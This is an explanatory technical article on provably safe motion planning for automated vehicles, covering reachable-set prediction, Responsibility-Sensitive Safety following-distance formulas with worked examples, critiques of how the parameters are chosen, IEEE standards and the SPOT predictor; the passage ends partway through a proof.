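# Provably safe motion planning that predicts where other road users could be: assumptions, guarantees and limits

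## What it means to plan against everything another road user could do

Motion planning software sets an automated vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Most planners use a forecast of what other road users will probably do. Provably safe motion planning instead accounts for every place that another car, cyclist or pedestrian could reach in that time, under stated limits on how they move. If the vehicle stays out of all those places and finishes in a position it can hold safely, a mathematical proof shows that it will not cause a collision. The proof applies only if other road users stay within the stated limits, which are the source of most of the subject's difficulty.

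*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) opens with a left turn across oncoming traffic. The car that does the planning is called the ego vehicle. Suppose it is waiting at a junction to turn left while another car approaches from the opposite direction at 50 km/h, 60 metres from the point where their routes cross. The ego vehicle needs three seconds to get across and clear of the other car's route. It plans a trajectory, which is a path together with the time at which the vehicle reaches each point. A path alone would not be enough here, as *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan) points out, because a car can follow the same path across a junction arbitrarily slowly.

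The oncoming car's occupancy is the ground that it covers, or could cover, at a given time. The planner derives it from the reachable set, which holds every combination of position, speed and heading that the car could reach by that time, starting from what the sensors measure now and staying within the assumed limits. The planner places the car's outline at every position and heading in the set, and the occupancy is all the ground that these outlines cover.

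### Three forecasts of one oncoming car

The simplest forecast is a single likely path. If the oncoming car holds its speed, it reaches the crossing point in 4.3 seconds, more than a second after the ego vehicle has left, so the turn looks safe. But as Pek, Koschi and Althoff note in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, this kind of check protects the ego vehicle only while the other driver does what the forecast assumed.

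Drivers do depart from the forecast, as one did during this same manoeuvre in June 2022. A driverless Cruise car was turning left in San Francisco as another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the other car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard. The other car swung out of its lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car near the back. The crash injured two people, according to Reuters (Shepardson, 2022).

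A second kind of forecast gives a probability distribution over the places where the oncoming car might be, and the planner picks a motion with a low probability of collision. Fraichard, who studies motion safety at the French institute Inria, grants that such models suit the uncertainty of real traffic, but they only allow the planner to minimise risk. Suppose the calculation gives one chance in 100,000 that the oncoming driver speeds up enough to reach the crossing within three seconds. That figure is useful for estimating risk over many left turns, but it doesn't rule out that this driver will speed up now. Fleets do make many such turns, and Cruise counted its crash as the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic.

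The calculated chance of a collision can also fall when the planner knows less. In fog, for example, the sensors may place an oncoming car only roughly. The distribution of its predicted positions then spreads over more road, and less of it may fall on the few square metres that the ego vehicle will cross. Statisticians who work on near misses between satellites call this probability dilution, which *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) defines as a collision probability that tends to zero as the uncertainty grows without limit. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) concludes that no single threshold on these probabilities will detect impending collisions with consistent reliability. A forecast of a car's motion over a few seconds probably seldom gets vague enough for dilution to dominate, but the effect is still a reason not to treat a low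 probability as proof of safety.

The third kind of forecast is a bounded set, a region that contains every permitted future without ranking them by likelihood. Fog makes this region bigger, so fewer turns pass the check, as should happen when visibility is poor. The region's size depends heavily on the motion bounds, the limits that the planner assumes on how others move. In their test scenarios, Pek and colleagues let vehicles speed up or slow down by at most 8 m/s², a rate that cars can reach when braking but hardly ever when speeding up. With that bound alone, the oncoming car could be at the crossing after 2.5 seconds, so the ego vehicle must wait. If the planner also assumes that nobody exceeds 60 km/h on this road, the earliest arrival moves back to 3.6 seconds and the three-second turn passes.

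### Why keeping clear of a set proves something

Write $O_{ego}(t)$ for the ground that the ego vehicle could cover at time $t$, and $O_B(t)$ for the ground that all the other road users could cover between them. The condition is that the two have no point in common at any moment up to the end of the plan, $t_h$:

$$\forall t \in [0, t_h]: \quad O_{ego}(t) \cap O_B(t) = \emptyset$$

Pek and colleagues state this as a theorem, and it follows almost directly from the definitions of the symbols. As long as the oncoming driver keeps to the bounds, that car is somewhere inside $O_B(t)$. The ego vehicle is somewhere inside $O_{ego}(t)$. A collision would require a point in both sets, and they share none. The argument doesn't use probabilities, and the result holds for this one turn as well as for a million. Simulation cannot give the same guarantee, because the scene could continue in infinitely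 many ways and a computer can run only finitely many of them.

The ego vehicle needs its own set because no car follows its plan exactly. Wind, road surface and sensor noise push it off its planned path, by more than a metre in some evasive manoeuvres, according to Althoff and Dolan. They compute the deviation for each plan instead of using a simpler fixed safety margin, because a margin wide enough for an emergency swerve would also prevent the car from driving slowly between two rows of parked vehicles.

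The method starts with bounds on how other road users can move and computes where they could be at each moment within those bounds. It then chooses a trajectory that keeps the ego vehicle out of those areas and ends in a state from which it can go on avoiding collisions. The end state matters because the check only covers the time up to $t_h$, and traffic keeps moving after that. None of these steps requires guessing what the oncoming driver intends.

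Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real driver exactly, but an over-approximation is enough for the proof. This is a set that certainly contains the true one and may contain more. If the set includes a swerve that no real car could make, the ego vehicle may miss a gap it could have taken, but the theorem no longer applies if the set leaves out a swerve that a real car can make. Koschi and Althoff therefore subtract what physics or the traffic rules forbid, rather than listing acceptable behaviours. If they forget to model a rule, the set is too large and the theorem still applies.

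Overestimating the set of positions another road user could reach does not invalidate the safety proof, but these sets grow quickly, and one that is too large can make driving impossible. Under the 8 m/s² acceleration bound alone, the oncoming car could after three seconds be 36 metres further on than its present speed would carry it. Fraichard observes that, over a long enough horizon, somebody could occupy any position on the road, and then no safe motion exists. Engineers call a planner conservative when it gives up safe and useful motions to keep its guarantee. Short horizons and traffic rules are the main ways to make it less conservative.

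The check also has to cover the time between one calculation and the next. A car at 50 km/h travels almost seven metres in half a second, which is more than its own length. If a program checked positions only every half-second, the car could be short of the ego vehicle's route at one check and past it at the next, and the program would miss the crossing. Planners therefore compute the occupancy for whole intervals. The occupancy $O([t_1, t_2])$ is the union of all the occupancies from $t_1$ to $t_2$. This treats the oncoming car as if it could be anywhere in that union for the entire interval, so the area is somewhat larger than it needs to be at any single instant. Shorter intervals reduce the excess but require more computation.

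### Safe in which sense

The ego vehicle can still be hit through no fault of its own. For example, the driver behind can run into it while it waits at the junction. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced the rule set Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. It then shows that no such action exists for a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars on every side. A manufacturer could keep its cars out of that situation only by keeping them parked.

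Researchers usually prove legal safety instead. *A legal safety concept for highly automated driving on highways* (Vanholme, Gruyer and colleagues, 2011) proposed a system that keeps its vehicle safe when all road users respect the traffic rules. Later literature emphasizes blame, requiring that the ego vehicle cause no collision, whatever others do within physical limits and the rules. If every road user met this standard, there would be no collisions. Under it, the ego vehicle at the junction must plan for an oncoming driver who brakes, holds speed or accelerates up to the assumed limit, but not for being rammed from behind.

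The Cruise crash is a borderline case for that guarantee. Police put most of the fault on the other driver, who was speeding and misusing a turning lane. A set of predicted motions that assumed every car obeys the speed limit and lane arrows would have missed what that driver did, just as the single forecast did. It could have included the driver's motion if it had allowed for some speeding and a lane change. Engineers therefore partly choose what counts as "every permitted motion", and allowing for more motions leaves the ego vehicle fewer gaps it can use.

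Passive safety assumes less about other road users. It requires only that the ego vehicle be at a standstill if a collision happens. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove it without traffic rules for robots among obstacles that may move anywhere, in any manner, up to a known top speed. However, an ego vehicle that stops halfway through its turn at the junction, across the oncoming lane, is still passively safe. Mitsch and colleagues call this going "kamikaze", and they also prove a stricter property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must leave others enough room to stop. That proof also assumes a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the others. These extra assumptions seem worth making for a road vehicle, since a car that stops in the wrong place can be the sole cause of a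 crash.

Both properties run into the question of what happens after the plan ends. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave a name to the states that a planner has to stay out of. An inevitable collision state is one from which every motion available to the vehicle ends in a crash sooner or later. It need not look dangerous. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, works through the case of a vehicle on a line with a fixed obstacle ahead. At speed $v$ and greatest braking $a_{max}$ it needs a distance of

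$$d(v) = \frac{v^2}{2a_{max}}$$

to stop. With braking of 8 m/s² that is 12 metres at 50 km/h and 48 metres at 100 km/h. Anywhere closer than that, the vehicle has not hit anything yet and has already lost. If the obstacle is itself approaching at a steady speed $v_b$, and never brakes, the distance becomes $(v + v_b)^2/2a_{max}$, and the only escape on a line is to reverse away from it. Two states that look identical can thus differ in whether a crash is inevitable, depending on what the other party will do next.

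That dependence makes inevitable collision states hard to use directly. The planner would have to know what other road users will do over unlimited time, and a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can always accept a state that leads to an unavoidable crash just beyond its horizon. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, instead look for invariably safe states, from which the vehicle can remain collision-free forever under the assumptions, and require every plan to end in one. Standing behind the stop line can be such a state, and so can driving down the exit road at a safe distance from the car in front. A position halfway across the oncoming lane may be collision-free when the plan ends but unsafe to stay in. If the ego vehicle cannot show that it will leave that lane, it either does not start the turn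 or keeps a fail-safe trajectory, a backup motion to a safe state, ready from the start.

### What stands in the "if"

Every version of the guarantee is conditional, and Althoff and Dolan are unusually explicit about the conditions. They assume that the sensors detect every road user who matters, that the models of the ego vehicle and of the others enclose all the real behaviour that could make the ego vehicle the cause of a crash, and that the bounds on noise and disturbance are wide enough. They also assume that other people obey the traffic rules, but if the system detects someone breaking a rule, it stops relying on that rule for that person. Althoff and Dolan also allow bounds that capture the possible values with a probability of, say, 99.999%. The guarantee then holds only with a certain probability too, so the distinction between sets and probabilities is less sharp in practice than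 in theory.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the assumptions to a contract in which each driver keeps certain limits and may rely on the others to keep them. Even a simple car-following proof has to assume that no comet will stop the car in front instantly. Proof can't establish whether people honour the contract. As Mitsch and colleagues put it, formal verification can show that a model contains no errors but not whether the model is realistic.

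A collision shows that at least one assumption behind the safety guarantee was false. Another road user may have broken the traffic rules, but the sensors could just as well have missed a cyclist, or a wet patch could have lengthened the braking distance. Pek and Althoff are therefore a little hasty in counting it as an advantage that, after a collision, one could verifiably argue that another road user had broken the rules. To judge any of these methods, whether it sets a following distance or clears a turn past a parked van, one needs to know what it assumes and how often those assumptions hold on a real street.

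## Following another car at a provably safe distance

Following another car in a single lane is the easiest case to prove safe, because the front car can endanger the rear car only by braking. It is enough to consider the rearmost position the front car could reach, which is where it would be if it braked as hard as the assumptions allow. If the rear car can stop behind it in that case, it can also do so when the front car brakes more gently, and it is safe when the front car doesn't brake at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye used this reasoning to derive a formula for the minimum gap, which is the starting point of their rule set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

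They wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. By their estimate, human driving causes about one death per million hours, and they expected the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after changing even one line of the planning software.

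### The formula, term by term

Let the rear car drive at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $b_f$, the strongest braking that the rear car allows for. The rear car's brakes act after a response time $\rho$, during which the car may accelerate at up to $a$. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, where $b_r$ is a rate it can guarantee.

Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and then brakes at at least 6 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

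During the response time the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$, which is 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres, and reaches $v_r + a\rho$ = 26 m/s. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes another $26^2/(2 \cdot 6)$ = 56.3 metres. The rear car therefore needs 69.1 metres to stop. But the front car doesn't stop on the spot either. It rolls on for $25^2/(2 \cdot 8)$ = 39.1 metres while braking, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The gap has to cover the difference:

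$$d_{min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\right]_+$$

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero. In the example the gap is 30.0 metres, or 1.2 seconds of driving, well below the two seconds that many drivers learn as a rule of thumb. The half-second of possible acceleration accounts for 4.5 of the 30 metres, mostly because the car then starts braking from a higher speed, and braking distance grows with the square of speed.

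The subtraction compares only the positions where the two cars stop, but it also rules out an earlier collision as long as $b_f$ is larger than $b_r$. From any moment at which the two cars have the same speed, the front one slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at standstill, as Hasuo works through case by case.

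This reasoning fails when the rear car has better brakes than the front car, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast found when they modelled the rule in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). If the rear car guarantees braking at 8 m/s² and the front car can manage only 4 m/s², with everything else as before, the formula gives a gap of zero. A program that applied the formula here, outside its premise, would accept two cars driving bumper to bumper. But the rear car needs 1.9 metres to avoid contact, because it gains 0.75 metres on the front car during the response time and another 1.1 metres before the two speeds match. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases, which makes a small correction.

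### From one emergency stop to a whole drive

The formula covers a single emergency stop. To extend it to a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than $d_{min}$, and they define a "proper response" for the rear car. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is at least $d_{min}$ again. If it stops while still too close, it must not set off.

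The proof is by induction over time. The rear car starts from standstill at a safe distance, since the rule forbids it to start any closer. The cars can't collide until the gap drops below the minimum, $d_{min}$. At the instant it begins to do so, the gap is still $d_{min}$, which is exactly enough for the proper response to succeed. The cars therefore don't collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument applies from there. This guarantee, a form of legal safety, has no time horizon, so a planner can use a safe following distance as the end state of a plan.

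In heavier traffic, a car applies the rule to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This works because the rule requires only the rear car of a pair to brake. If front cars also had to speed up when another car approached from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The lateral rule has the same structure. Two cars are a safe sideways distance apart if both could accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways, and still have a small clearance. The rule ignores small wobbles because no car holds a perfectly straight line. A collision requires both the gap along the road and the sideways gap to be unsafe, and the one that became unsafe last determines the proper response. Two cars side by side on a motorway already have no safe gap along the road, so if one drifts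 towards the other and makes the sideways gap unsafe too, it has to stop moving sideways. Similarly, a driver who cuts in a few metres ahead of the ego vehicle is responsible for the short gap.

### What a theorem prover has checked

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, rebuilt the longitudinal proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their model is a program that repeatedly picks an acceleration for each car and then moves the cars according to the differential equations for speed and position. The program may pick any acceleration the rules permit, so the proof covers every controller that follows the rules.

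A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no round of the loop can make false. With the cars at positions $x_r$ and $x_f$, it is

$$x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} \;\leq\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The left side is where the rear car would stop if it braked now at its guaranteed rate, and the right side is where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as possible. In the example, these points are 52.1 and 69.1 metres ahead of the rear car's present position, so they are 17 metres apart. Half a second of the worst permitted behaviour would close that gap completely.

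Strauss and Mitsch also proved that with any shorter gap, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. They proved both results for cars driving towards each other in one lane as well. They left the lateral rule for future work because a car can reverse its sideways direction without first stopping, so the longitudinal argument doesn't apply. Their model omits tyre friction, and they translated it into Python assuming exact computer arithmetic.

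They also derived monitors that check whether a real car departs from the model as it drives. In one simulated test, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm early enough that the proper response would have prevented the crash.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) object that RSS relies on common-sense behaviour and lacks a full formal specification. This objection is weak for the car-following rule, which is precise enough for a theorem prover. It is stronger for the rest of RSS, which starts from five plain-language rules such as "Do not cut-in recklessly". Hasuo, who is sympathetic to the approach, concedes that these rules have no formal definition. He can prove that the proper response avoids a collision, but he argues only informally that it also counts as responsible driving.

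The RSS rule for evasive manoeuvres is formal, but its guarantee is weak because it relies on a single forecast of the other driver's motion. When another driver has already broken the rules, the ego vehicle must dodge if it can do so without causing another accident. To plan the dodge, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the other driver keeps the current acceleration or, if braking, continues to brake until stopped.

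### When the front car brakes harder than assumed

In the earlier example, two cars travel at 25 m/s with 30.0 metres between them. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops within $25^2/(2 \cdot 10)$ = 31.3 metres instead of 39.1. The rear car still needs 69.1 metres, so the gap should have been 37.8 metres, which is 7.8 metres more than it was.

The front car comes to rest after 2.5 seconds, 61.3 metres ahead of where the rear car was when the braking began. The rear car covers 12.75 metres of this before its brakes act and has 48.5 metres left. Its speed on reaching the front car is

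$$\sqrt{26^2 - 2 \cdot 6 \cdot 48.5} \approx 9.7 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 35 km/h. The proof assumed at most 8 m/s², so it doesn't cover this case. The rear car may also be lucky. The 6 m/s² is only what it can guarantee, and if its brakes happened to deliver 8 m/s², it would stop with about six metres to spare.

The gap is sensitive to the other assumptions as well. Each line below changes one condition in the example and leaves the rest alone.

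| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0 m |
| 10% downhill slope, which costs each car about 1 m/s² of braking | 35.7 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 37.8 m |
| Rear car guarantees only 5 m/s² | 41.3 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 47.7 m |
| Front car can stop on the spot | 69.1 m |

The last line amounts to assuming that the front car can stop instantly. The car can never brake harder than that, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this option because it would keep traffic from flowing normally.

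### Brakes, tyres and roads that nobody knows exactly

Koopman and colleagues ask where the numbers in RSS should come from. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded their study and employed one of the authors, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to work.

The rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake. Few cars can brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some probably can, because owners fit better tyres and brakes. The strength of the driver's leg also affects braking. The greatest braking force equals the force pressing the car onto the road times the friction coefficient between tyre and road, which can exceed 1 for some materials. A rigorous proof therefore can't assume a limit on the front car's braking unless the tyres people may buy are also restricted.

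The rear car's own braking ability is also uncertain. Brakes weaken when they overheat or get wet, and cold or worn tyres grip less. Cornering uses some of the grip needed for braking. The two cars may also brake on different surfaces. In snow, for example, the front car's wheels can be in a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

The formula needs the gap and both cars' speeds, and every sensor reading has some error. Averaging over many readings reduces the error, but a car in an emergency has no time to collect many. There is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash.

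Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap for a range of braking abilities, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s and the rear car accelerating at up to 0.3 g during a half-second response time. If the rear car brakes at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and its minimum braking is only 0.05 g, the gap is 695.3 metres. The gaps ranged from 1.4 metres, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind a front car with very poor ones, to 727.2 metres, for a rear car on ice behind a front car whose braking has no upper limit. A manufacturer that used one set of values to cover every road would have to leave about 700 metres on a dry motorway, and other drivers would immediately fill the space.

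Even that might not be enough. In their most extreme case, the front car slides down an icy valley, up the other side and then backwards into the car following it. A more ordinary failure occurs when the front car swerves aside and reveals a stationary lorry. Suppose that in the worked example the front car's rear bumper is 25 metres from the lorry when the lorry comes into view. The rear car needs 69 metres to stop but has only 55, so it hits the lorry at 13 m/s, even though it was always at a safe distance from the car in front. RSS has a separate rule about caution where visibility is limited, and a careful planner would need it here.

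Koopman and colleagues object to choosing the numbers once and then calling every car that uses them proven safe, but their critique does not refute the theorem. They propose dividing a vehicle's operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry and flat, or icy and steep, and proving a safe gap for each. Which region the car is in is still a matter of probability. They admit that this might look like merely moving the uncertainty, but it at least separates what can be proved from what depends on evidence about the road.

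### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, because a limit on the front car's braking in effect defines what one driver may expect of another. The industry has not yet agreed on values, but in April 2022 the international engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, for choosing which assumptions to make. It sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to include in common traffic scenarios (IEEE, 2022).

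When a car follows another road user, the model makes one such assumption, that the road user in front brakes no harder than some maximum. If somebody is driving behind the car, the model must also assume limits on that driver's acceleration, braking and response time. The slides presenting the draft (IEEE, 2022) show these limits as symbols without numbers. The developer chooses values that cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the draft defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

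That definition doesn't specify how rare a sprint into the road has to be before a developer may ignore it. The slides list pedestrian speeds from earlier studies, with averages at crossings between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s and a highest figure of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, the pace of an Olympic sprinter. A model built on the highest figure would have to treat pedestrians on almost every pavement as a threat.

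According to the scope statement on the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system. It therefore leaves out much of what worried Koopman and colleagues.

Regulators had supplied very few numbers when the slides appeared. The slides quote a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which increases the following distance in the worked example from 30 metres to 37.8. They also quote a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure and keeping the car's own braking within 5 m/s² would require 49.1 metres, almost exactly the two-second distance.

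In April 2025 IEEE published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), which describes ways to find values for the assumptions, update them as a scene develops and validate the choice. An amendment to the standard, 2846a, covers more scenarios and road users. In May 2026 IEEE reported that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer (IEEE, 2026). The working group's eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. So the firms whose cars use the values still largely choose them, and a firm's car can keep up with traffic more easily if the firm assumes that others brake more gently.

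Parameter values can be estimated from recorded traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the IEEE standard's method to uniD, a dataset of observed road users, to obtain numerical bounds. This is better than guessing, but the hardest braking in a dataset is only the hardest that anyone needed during the recording. Emergency stops are rare, and a dataset without one will give a braking limit that is too low. According to a review in *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), studies that tune RSS to ordinary driving have a related problem, because values that match average human behaviour may be too aggressive for bad weather and too conservative for good weather.

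### Letting the car adjust its own assumptions

If no single set of values suits all roads, the car could change them as it drives. Yang and colleagues do this with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text. Every two seconds, it uses the front camera image to label the road as dry, wet or snowy, along with the weather, time of day and street lighting. A table converts the road label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The coefficient limits both the braking assumed in the RSS formula and the total grip available for braking and steering together. Poor visibility adds a further margin to the gap.

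In the hardest test in the driving simulator CARLA, a front car braked sharply to a halt on dry, wet or snowy roads, and the adaptive controller completed all 54 runs. The same controller with its values fixed for good conditions completed 82% overall and half of the runs on snow. In most of its failures, it slid out of its lane rather than hitting the car in front, because its settings assumed dry grip and it braked and steered too hard. The adaptive version also slowed down before snowy bends. In separate tests, it kept an average gap of 24 metres on a clear day and 48 metres on an unlit night.

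Under the RSS theorem, the rear car will not hit the front car if it can brake at a given rate. The theorem still holds when a neural network supplies that rate, but the network's label is only evidence, not proof, that the car can brake that hard. The network classified the road surface correctly in 99.4% of 1,056 test images, which leaves about six errors, and the test images came from the same simulator as the training images. It has no label for black ice. Its accuracy is good for a classifier but far short of one failure in a billion hours. Classifying the road repeatedly may not help much either, since the network will probably repeat a mistake if it sees the same stretch of road two seconds later.

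The size of a mistake also matters. Suppose the cars in the worked example are on snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.2 for the rear car, and the front car can still brake at 8 m/s². The formula then gives a gap of 146 metres. If the network misclassifies the snow as a wet road, the gap falls to 60 metres. The shorter gap may not cause a crash, because a front car on the same snow can't brake at 8 m/s² either. It is dangerous in the case Koopman and colleagues described, where the front car is on a cleared track and the rear car is on ice beside the track.

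The design is partly defensible because the network can only lengthen the gap that the fixed controller would keep. That controller already assumes the best conditions, and every other label reduces the assumed braking or adds distance. A wrong label can therefore at worst remove some of the extra caution. This seems sound as an addition to a car that people already accept as safe. On snow, however, the fixed values aren't safe by themselves, so the car's safety there depends on the label being correct.

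Changing the values during a drive also undermines the induction. The proof assumes that the gap shrinks gradually to the minimum and that the rear car responds as soon as the gap reaches it. When the road changes from dry to snowy, the minimum increases suddenly, and a car that was at a safe distance can be far too close even though it was driven correctly.

Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) handle such a jump in another parameter, the response time, in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. Their car can hand its trajectory planning to a remote server over a wireless link, which saves energy but slows its reactions. Suppose the response time is 0.5 seconds with the car's own planner and 1 second with the server, and switching back takes 0.1 seconds. With the speeds and braking rates of the worked example, the car may use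 the server while the gap is above 47.7 metres. Between 47.7 and 33.5 metres, it keeps using the server but gets its own planner ready. At 33.5 metres, it switches back and brakes. This distance already includes an allowance for the switching time.

This works as long as the delays have reliable upper limits and the car decides when to switch, but the car can't control the weather. To keep the guarantee on snow, it must already have the longer gap when its wheels reach the snow, so it must recognise the snow from far enough away to drop back in time. At 25 m/s, the car travels 50 metres between successive labels from the vision-language model.

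## Computing every place a car, cyclist or pedestrian could reach

Car following has a single worst case, hard braking by the front car, but at a junction no single action is always the worst. An oncoming driver may brake, speed up or turn, and which of these is dangerous depends on where the ego vehicle will be at the time. The planner must therefore compute the whole region each road user could reach, and recompute it with every sensor update.

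Researchers at TUM have built a program for this called SPOT (Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants). The method began at Carnegie Mellon University. Althoff and Dolan reasoned in 2014 that a car has to check its plans while it drives because every traffic situation is different, and they tested this with an automated car at the university. Their predictor could handle only single lanes without forks. Althoff and Magdici extended it to roads with several lanes, forks and lane changes in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (2016). A year later, Koschi and Althoff added junctions in *SPOT* and released the program as open-source code. Their 2020 version also covers pedestrians, cyclists and road users hidden from the sensors.

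### A disc of possible positions

No sensor is exact, so the prediction for each road user starts from a set of possible states. If the sensors put a car's speed between 13 and 14 m/s, the set includes every speed in that range. It covers the uncertainty in the car's position, heading and size in the same way.

SPOT's simplest model reduces the car to a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit $a_{max}$. Suppose the point starts at $x_0$ with velocity $v_0$. Without accelerating, it would be at $x_0 + v_0t$ after time $t$. Steady acceleration $a$ in some direction shifts it from there by $\frac{1}{2}at^2$. The reachable positions therefore form a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$:

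$$c(t) = x_0 + v_0 t, \qquad r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max}t^2$$

The car stays inside the disc even if the driver varies the acceleration, because it travels furthest in any direction by accelerating fully in that direction from the start. The same limit can apply in every direction because a tyre has about the same grip lengthways and sideways. Braking and steering share this grip, so a car that uses all of it for braking cannot steer.

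When the starting state is uncertain, each possible start has its own disc, and the program combines the discs into one region. An error of 1 m/s in the measured speed moves the edge of that region outwards by three metres after three seconds.

The program also has to place the car's outline at each position, so it needs the car's heading, which a model that treats the car as a point doesn't provide. In their 2020 version, Koschi and Althoff derive a limit on how far the heading can turn in time $t$. The limit is $\arcsin(a_{max}t/v_0)$ as long as the car can't yet have stopped. For a car at 50 km/h with an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², this is 35 degrees after one second. After 1.7 seconds the car could have stopped, so the program allows every heading from then on.

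### A second limit along the lane

The disc overestimates where a car could go, because it assumes the car can accelerate at 8 m/s² at any speed and drive through houses. A second model limits the car's progress along the road. It uses a digital map of short lane segments called lanelets, each with a left and a right edge, and joins them into every route the car could take.

Along each route the car can't exceed a speed cap, which is the speed limit plus an allowance for speeding. Its acceleration also falls as it gets faster, because an engine's power equals force times speed. Above a switching speed $v_S$, the greatest acceleration is

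$$a(v) = a_{max}\,\frac{v_S}{v}$$

These limits give a distance, but in a bend the car's position also depends on the line the driver takes. The program must use the shortest line, since that gets the car furthest round the bend. Finding that line exactly takes too long, so Althoff and Magdici follow the inner edge of the bend. Where the road starts to curve the other way, they jump to the opposite edge without counting the distance across. No car can drive this line, but it is never longer than a real one, so using it never places the front limit too far back. The model treats the full width of the lane up to that limit as reachable and doesn't require the car to slow down for bends.

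The lane model can't supply a rear limit in the same way, so the program takes it from the disc. A driver who brakes on a wide line through a bend makes less progress than one who brakes on the shortest line, so a rear limit computed along the shortest line could be too far forward.

### Three seconds ahead of one car

As an example, suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at the speed limit of 13.89 m/s (50 km/h). Its maximum acceleration is 8 m/s², the power limit applies above 7 m/s, and the speed cap is 1.2 × 13.89 = 16.67 m/s. Distances below are measured forward from the car's current position and ignore its length.

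After three seconds, the centre of the disc is at 13.89 × 3 = 41.7 metres, and its radius is ½ × 8 × 3² = 36 metres. The disc alone therefore extends from 5.7 to 77.7 metres ahead.

For the front limit along the lane, the car is already above 7 m/s, so its acceleration is 8 × 7/$v$ = 56/$v$, which is only 4 m/s² at the start. The square of its speed then grows steadily:

$$v^2 = 13.89^2 + 112\,t$$

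The car reaches the cap of 16.67 m/s after 0.76 seconds. The distance it covers in that time is

$$\frac{16.67^3 - 13.89^3}{3 \cdot 56} \approx 11.6 \text{ m}$$

It drives the remaining 2.24 seconds at the cap, which adds 37.4 metres. The front limit is therefore 49.0 metres.

The rear limit is how far the car travels while braking at 8 m/s². It stops after 1.74 seconds, having covered 13.89²/(2 × 8) = 12.1 metres. After that, the rear edge of the disc moves backwards, because a point that keeps accelerating backwards starts to reverse. The program assumes that cars don't reverse on the road, so it keeps the limit at 12.1 metres.

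Together, the limits leave 36.9 metres of lane, about half the disc's 72-metre diameter. The disc also extends 36 metres to either side, and the program discards any part of that area that isn't road.

### Why the overlap of two rough models is safe

Each model describes a car that can do more than a real one. The point ignores engine power, and the lane model ignores the grip that a car needs for cornering. Let $R$ be the true reachable set, and let $A$ and $B$ be the sets from the two models. Every position in $R$ is in $A$, and every position in $R$ is also in $B$, so all of them are in the overlap:

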